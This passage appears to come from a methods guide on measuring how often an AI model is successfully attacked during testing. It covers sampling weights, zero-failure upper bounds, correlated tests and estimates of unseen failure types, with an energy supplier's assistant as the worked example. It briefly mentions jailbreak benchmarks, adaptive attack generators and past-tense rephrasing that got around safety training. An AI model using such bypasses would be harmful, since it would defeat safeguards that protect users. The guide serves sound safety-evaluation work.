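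Neither flat nor traffic weights reflect how much a failure matters. The supplier can account for this by multiplying each group's contribution by the harm of one failure. Suppose failures in other languages are ten times as harmful as the rest, perhaps because most of them are false promises not to disconnect someone. Per 100 attempts, A then causes 0.20 + 0.32 + 4.00 = 4.52 units of harm and B causes 3.5, so A is worse again. If those failures were only five times as harmful, A would cause 2.52 units and be better than B. The ranking changes at a factor of about 7.5, and the supplier can't determine the right factor from test results.

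An average can also hide rare, severe harm. Liu and colleagues used average performance in earlier runs to choose between generated programs and a cautious fallback. This did slightly better on average than always using the fallback, but it caused severe slowdowns in 5 of 20 cases, while the fallback caused none. The supplier should list its worst failures separately, however it weights the average.

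### One set for both purposes

The same test set can be used to find failures and to estimate how often they occur, as long as the tests are weighted differently for each purpose. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021) argues that a tester of neural networks can deliberately look for failures and still get an accurate estimate of performance in use. *DeepSample* (2024) formally defines the aim as choosing a small sample that exposes as many failures as possible and gives an unbiased estimate with as little random error as possible.

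The solution is to record each test's probability of selection, πᵢ, and give the test a weight of 1/πᵢ:

estimated failure rate = (sum of 1/πᵢ over the tests that failed) / (sum of 1/πᵢ over all tests).

Suppose the supplier has 10,000 logged attempts and draws 100 at random from each of the four groups. It runs them on assistant A and gets the expected number of failures.

| Group | Logged attempts | Probability of selection | Attempts each test represents | Failures found | Failures represented |
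| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short English chats | 7,000 | 1/70 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Long English chats | 2,000 | 1/20 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| English phone calls | 800 | 1/8 | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| Other languages | 200 | 1/2 | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| **Total** | 10,000 | | | 25 | 92 |

The estimate is 92/10,000, or 0.92%, the same as the traffic-weighted average. The supplier has 25 failures to study, while 400 draws from the whole log would find about four. The estimate's typical error is also smaller, at about a quarter of a percentage point instead of nearly half a point.

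For assistant B, which fails only in short English chats, the flat draw finds 5 failures instead of 14 and raises the typical error from 0.9 to 1.5 points. A compromise of 160 tests for the largest group and 80 for each of the others would find about 20 failures in A and 8 in B. Asgari and colleagues also found that statistical sampling strategies didn't systematically sacrifice one aim for the other.

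*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) applies this correction, although it inspected software instead of testing a model. It looks for security flaws in skills, which are packages of instructions and sometimes scripts that extend what an AI agent can do. Only 11.5% of the 31,132 skills included scripts, but the researchers made them 40% of their sample to have enough to study. They also took half the sample from each of two websites, although one hosted 64.4% of all skills. Of the sampled skills, 38.7% had flaws. Weighting reduced the estimate to 27.3%, close to the 26.1% that automated detection gave for the full collection.

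The same correction works for a model's answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes sampling answers so that harmful ones are more common, then giving those answers less weight to compensate. For most requests in a public benchmark, 1,000 answers sampled this way gave about the same estimate as 10,000 sampled normally. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar method for conversations, sampling more of those likely to go wrong to estimate failures too rare for a simple random sample.

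Weights can't correct for a group that had no chance of selection. They also can't correct a set of messages from an archive search, because the search kept messages that succeeded and their probability of selection is unknown. With generated messages, the supplier can use traffic shares to correct the mixture of groups but not the messages within each group. If the generated messages are more cleverly argued than real customers' messages, the measured failure rate will be too high for every group.

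The supplier should store each test's group, origin and probability of selection, leaving the probability blank where it is unknown. A test without a recorded probability can still expose a fault, but the supplier should leave its result out of the estimated rate.

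## Stating what the results show

Suppose the energy supplier runs 520 tests on a new version of its assistant, and the assistant passes every one. The result supports a narrower claim than "the assistant is safe", and that claim depends on how many tests the supplier ran, how it drew them and how much they resemble one another.

### Zero failures in 520 tests

If an assistant fails a share *p* of the time and the tests are independent, its chance of passing all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

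upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

Kaur applies this formula to AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, and gets 0.57%, or about one failure in 174. An assistant that fails more often than that would pass all 520 tests less than 5% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 0.57%, because that probability also depends on what the supplier knew beforehand.

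Failure rates below the bound can still matter. An assistant that fails 0.1% of the time would have a 59.4% chance of passing all 520 tests, but it would fail about 100 times over 100,000 attempts.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing all 520 tests | Tests needed to cut that chance below 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 |

Kaur uses these figures to argue against dismissing clean results altogether. If the supplier wants to know whether the failure rate is 1% or 0.5%, 520 clean tests favour the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3.

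Kaur also says that at a 1% rate a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure would. That comparison is a little misleading, because both results would favour the lower rate. A 1% rate would produce about five failures in 520 tests, so one failure is still fewer than expected. When failures are as rare as 0.1%, a single failure does count against the assistant, and is stronger evidence than a clean result.

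The bound also depends on what counts as one test. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's Claude 2, which produced a harmful answer to 4 of 328 prompts, or 1.2%. Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, so the share of answers that were harmful is unknown. Users would care about that share because they receive individual answers.

When an expert sends a model a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, the whole campaign counts as one trial. How much the supplier learns if it fails depends on how well the campaign separates safe models from unsafe ones. In an example with invented rates, Kaur considers a campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold, as much as from about 4,400 clean benchmark tests at a 0.1% failure rate. If the campaign would instead succeed against 85% of safe models,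 the odds rise by a factor of only 1.5. The supplier could estimate the success rate against unsafe models by running the campaign on old versions of the assistant with known faults. The rate against safe models is harder to estimate, since nobody can be sure that a reference model is safe.

### Scenarios with no tests

The 0.57% bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the 520 tests. If all of those tests were in English, an assistant that gave in to every Urdu-speaking customer would still pass them all. Adding more English tests would lower the bound without making the Urdu failures more likely to appear.

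If the supplier knows what share *w* of real attempts its tests represent, it can still calculate a worst case:

overall failure rate ≤ *w* × upper bound + (1 − *w*) × 100%.

The overall rate could be as high as 2.6% if *w* = 98%, and just over 30% if *w* = 70%. These limits hold only if the tests resemble real attempts within the part they represent, and Kaur's comparison of public benchmarks with real queries is a reason not to take that for granted. If *w* is unknown, the clean result puts no limit on the overall rate.

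Testing a scenario only a few times is little better than not testing it. Excluding phone calls in Polish and Urdu, which go to human staff, the supplier has 270 possible scenarios. If it spread 520 tests evenly over them, most would get two tests each, and two passes give an upper bound of 78% on the failure rate. The overall bound would still be 0.57% for that even mixture, but the supplier could say almost nothing about any one scenario.

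Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that finding no risks doesn't mean the risks are low, because bugs often escape detection, particularly when red teams have limited access or resources. The outcome can also depend on who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attack there are and which tools the model can use. So if two testers find no problems in an afternoon without access to the billing tools, their result is weak evidence about an assistant that can change a customer's tariff.

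Tests miss some failures because nobody thought of them. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which putting harmful requests in the past tense was enough to get around safety training. They also describe a study of language models given extra training to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable versions.

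### Similar tests carry less information

The formula for the bound treats the 520 tests as independent. Suppose they are in fact about 21 seed messages, with 25 rewordings of each. If the assistant handles one rewording correctly, it will probably handle most of the others too, so they add less information than unrelated tests would. The standard correction, which Kaur takes from survey statistics, is

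design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

effective number of tests = *n* / design effect,

where *m* is the average group size and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. A ρ of 0 means that results within a group are no more alike than results from different groups. A ρ of 1 means that the tests in a group always pass or fail together. With *m* = 25 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 tests carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. With ρ = 1, they would be worth only 21, one for each seed.

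The correlation can be much higher than 0.1. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on maintaining industrial equipment, builds about 45 questions from each rule. Across 30 models, the average correlation within a rule was 0.896, which made several thousand questions equivalent to about 130 independent ones. The margin of error grew from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, too wide to separate three leading models that scored within a point of one another.

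A tiny correlation can also matter if the groups are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined differences between closely ranked models on MMLU-Pro, which has about 859 questions in each of 14 subjects. The median correlation was 0.001, but the median design effect was 1.88. For one pair of models, whose difference came mostly from particular subjects, the design effect was 31.5. The number of questions needed to tell them apart rose from 432 to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains.

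### Why 153 is an approximation

The design effect measures how much grouping increases the variance of an average. The chance of seeing no failures at all depends on more than the variance, because it matters how the failures bunch together. Kaur therefore advises against putting the effective number of tests into the formula for the upper bound, and recommends a beta-binomial model instead. This model gives each group its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution with an average of *p*. The chance that all *m* tests in a group pass is

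[*b* / (*a* + *b*)] × [(*b* + 1) / (*a* + *b* + 1)] × … × [(*b* + *m* − 1) / (*a* + *b* + *m* − 1)],

with *a* = *p*(1 − ρ)/ρ and *b* = (1 − *p*)(1 − ρ)/ρ. Raising this to the power of the number of groups gives the chance of a completely clean result. For the supplier's 520 tests, with ρ = 0.1, the three calculations give quite different answers.

| Calculation | 95% upper bound after no failures | Chance that an assistant with a 0.1% failure rate passes |
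| --- | --- | --- |
| 520 independent tests | 0.57% | 59% |
| 153 independent tests | 1.9% | 86% |
| Beta-binomial model | 1.2% | 77% |

Ignoring the groups makes the bound half as large as it should be, while the shortcut makes it too large.

The beta-binomial model needs a value for ρ, which the supplier can't estimate from a clean result because every group has the same result. The supplier would have to estimate ρ from a version of the assistant that failed some of the tests, or assume a cautious value. The choice affects the bound, which would be 3.7% with ρ = 0.5.

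When some tests do fail, the supplier can fit a mixed model, which estimates the overall failure rate and the variation between groups together. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend such models for AI benchmarks in the NIST publication *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. NIST's summary of the publication also distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of questions they represent. Grouping matters most for estimating accuracy on the wider population. If the supplier only wants to know how the assistant did on these 520 messages, it can count the failures.

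Another common method keeps the simple average and adjusts its standard error to account for the groups. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, this adjustment needs about 50 groups and tends to understate the uncertainty with fewer. The supplier's 21 seeds would be too few for this method.

### Estimating the types of failure still unseen

A tester who has found many failures may want to know whether different ones remain. Suppose the supplier has collected 200 failures and sorted them into types, and 12 of the types have appeared only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will be a new type is

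types seen once / failures observed = 12/200 = 6%.

If we pick one of the 200 failures at random, the chance that its type doesn't appear among the other 199 is exactly 12 in 200. The next failure should have about the same chance of being a type not yet seen.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought this estimate into software testing from ecology, where researchers use it to judge how many species a survey has missed. Böhme divided by the number of tests instead of the number of failures. If the supplier needed 4,000 tests to find its 200 failures, the chance that the next test reveals a new type is 12/4,000, or 0.3%.

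In one of Böhme's examples, an automatic testing tool ran an image-processing program for a week. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths through the program had occurred exactly once, which gives an estimate that about 7 in a million further inputs would reveal a new path. After 24 hours, 95 paths had occurred exactly once, and the estimate had fallen to about 0.8 in a million.

Many types can remain unseen even when the chance of meeting a new one is low. A related formula, Chao1, estimates the number of unseen types as roughly *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), where *f*₁ types have appeared once and *f*₂ twice. If six of the supplier's types had appeared twice, the estimate would be 12²/(2 × 6), or 12 unseen types. Together those 12 would account for only about 6% of failures, but one of them could be a false promise not to disconnect someone.

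The estimate is also less precise than it looks. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a margin of error that holds for any distribution of types. With 200 failures and 95% confidence, that margin is 36 percentage points, which guarantees only that the chance is below about 42%. The real error will usually be much smaller, but the supplier shouldn't treat 6% and 8% as different.

The estimated chance of a new type depends heavily on how finely the supplier sorts the failures. In Kwon and colleagues' comparison of generators, Jailbreak-R1's 75 successes formed 75 separate groups, which would make the estimate 100%. A coarser grouping of the same attacks might have produced a low figure. The supplier also has to count failures before removing duplicates, because a list with one entry per type would make every type look as if it had appeared once.

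### Why adaptive generators break the estimate

Good-Turing assumes that each observation is an independent draw and that the probabilities stay fixed. A generator that learns from its successes violates both assumptions. Suppose it takes the supplier's 12 rare failures and writes one successful variation of each. There are now 212 failures, every type has appeared at least twice, and the estimate drops from 6% to zero. The supplier has learned nothing about other types, because the generator only revisited types it had already found.

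Böhme's 2018 experiments suggested that the estimates work reasonably well even for an adaptive tool. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that the standard estimates systematically and substantially understate the remaining risk. As the tool learns, its chance of finding a particular error goes up. A tester who trusts the estimate might stop a run that would need to be orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk.

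One proposed remedy is to wait until the number of types seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice, on the theory that feedback has little influence by then. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) describes planned experiments to test this, including a comparison with random testing, but reports no results. For now, the supplier should apply the estimate only to failures from random draws, not to those from a search or a trained generator.

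The estimate can also be too high if one test reveals several types at once. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) imagine a program whose hundredth test reaches a long, unexplored section of code. The number of elements seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021, which raises the estimated probability to 10.21, even though a probability cannot exceed 1. They instead count the tests that contain at least one element seen only once, which gives 3/100. On real programs, this cut the typical error to a fifth. A long conversation in which the assistant breaks five policies for the first time should likewise count once.

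Even a correct estimate describes only the source of the tests. Böhme notes that the results for the testing tool apply only to inputs the tool can generate. The same formula estimates what the next user will encounter only when it is applied to problems that users encounter, as Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) do in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*. They call the result an upper bound because it is too high on average. But in one of their simulations, with 20 equally common bugs and 25 observations, it was at least as high as the true value only 53% of the time, so it is better to treat it as an estimate than as a guarantee.

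### A short report, filled in

Published results often lack the numbers that these calculations need. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with both an exact number of failures and an exact number of tests, and no harm rate with enough information about how the tests depended on one another. Academic papers have a similar problem. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark articles, 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

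Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields for each category of harm. Most of the fields are statistical, and none lists the features, so a reader could know the upper bound without knowing which situations it leaves out. The shorter template below includes the list. The example uses the 400 logged attempts on which the supplier tested assistant A, plus 100 generated messages, five for each of the 20 combinations in the pairwise plan. The figures are invented.

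| Field | The supplier's entry |
| --- | --- |
| System and scoring | Assistant A with its billing tools; one attempt per test; a model as judge, with staff checking every failure and 50 passes |
| Features | Request type, language, customer's situation, conversation length and channel |
| Exclusions and known gaps | No phone calls in Polish or Urdu, because staff take them; permission to act for a relative is not yet on the list |
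| Coverage by combination | 17 of 17 values; 111 of 111 pairs; 241 of 345 groups of three; 96 of 270 scenarios |
| Origin of the tests | 400 attempts drawn at random from 10,000 in the logs, 100 from each of four groups; 100 generated messages; none from an adaptive search |
| Weights | Each logged attempt represents 70, 20, 8 or 2 attempts, depending on its group; generated messages don't count towards the estimated rate |
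| Group correlation | Logged attempts: one per customer, treated as independent. Generated messages: 20 groups of five, with ρ estimated at 0.47, so 100 tests are worth about 35 |
| Types of failure | 25 logged failures of nine types, three of them seen once, so about a 12% chance that the next failure in the same mixture is new |

The results should be separate for each scenario or, if there are too few tests for that, for each group of scenarios.

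| Tests | Failures | Failure rate | 95% upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short English chats | 0 of 100 | 0% | 3.0% |
| Long English chats | 1 of 100 | 1% | 4.7% |
| English phone calls | 4 of 100 | 4% | 8.9% |
| Other languages | 20 of 100 | 20% | 27.7% |
| Generated messages | 9 of 100, three in each of three combinations | Not an estimate of real use | – |

Weighted by real use, the estimated failure rate is 0.92%. Before the supplier quotes that figure, the zero in the first row deserves more attention than the 20% in the fourth. The first row covers short English chats, which make up 70% of real attempts. Finding no failures in 100 tests is compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%, which would add 2.1 percentage points to the total. If 520 tests in that group found no failures, the most it could plausibly add would fall to 0.4 points.

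If the supplier later runs an adaptive search, it should report the failures found that way in a separate table, with the number of attempts the search was allowed. Zhang and colleagues do something similar with CART, Microsoft's adaptive testing system. They keep a complete record of how CART reached each finding, and state that their results describe what the system discovered and do not estimate failure rates in real deployment.

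Before it sees any results, the supplier should also write down its groups, its number of tests and the failure rate it will accept. Otherwise it could later merge "other languages" into a larger group, and the 20% would no longer appear in the table.
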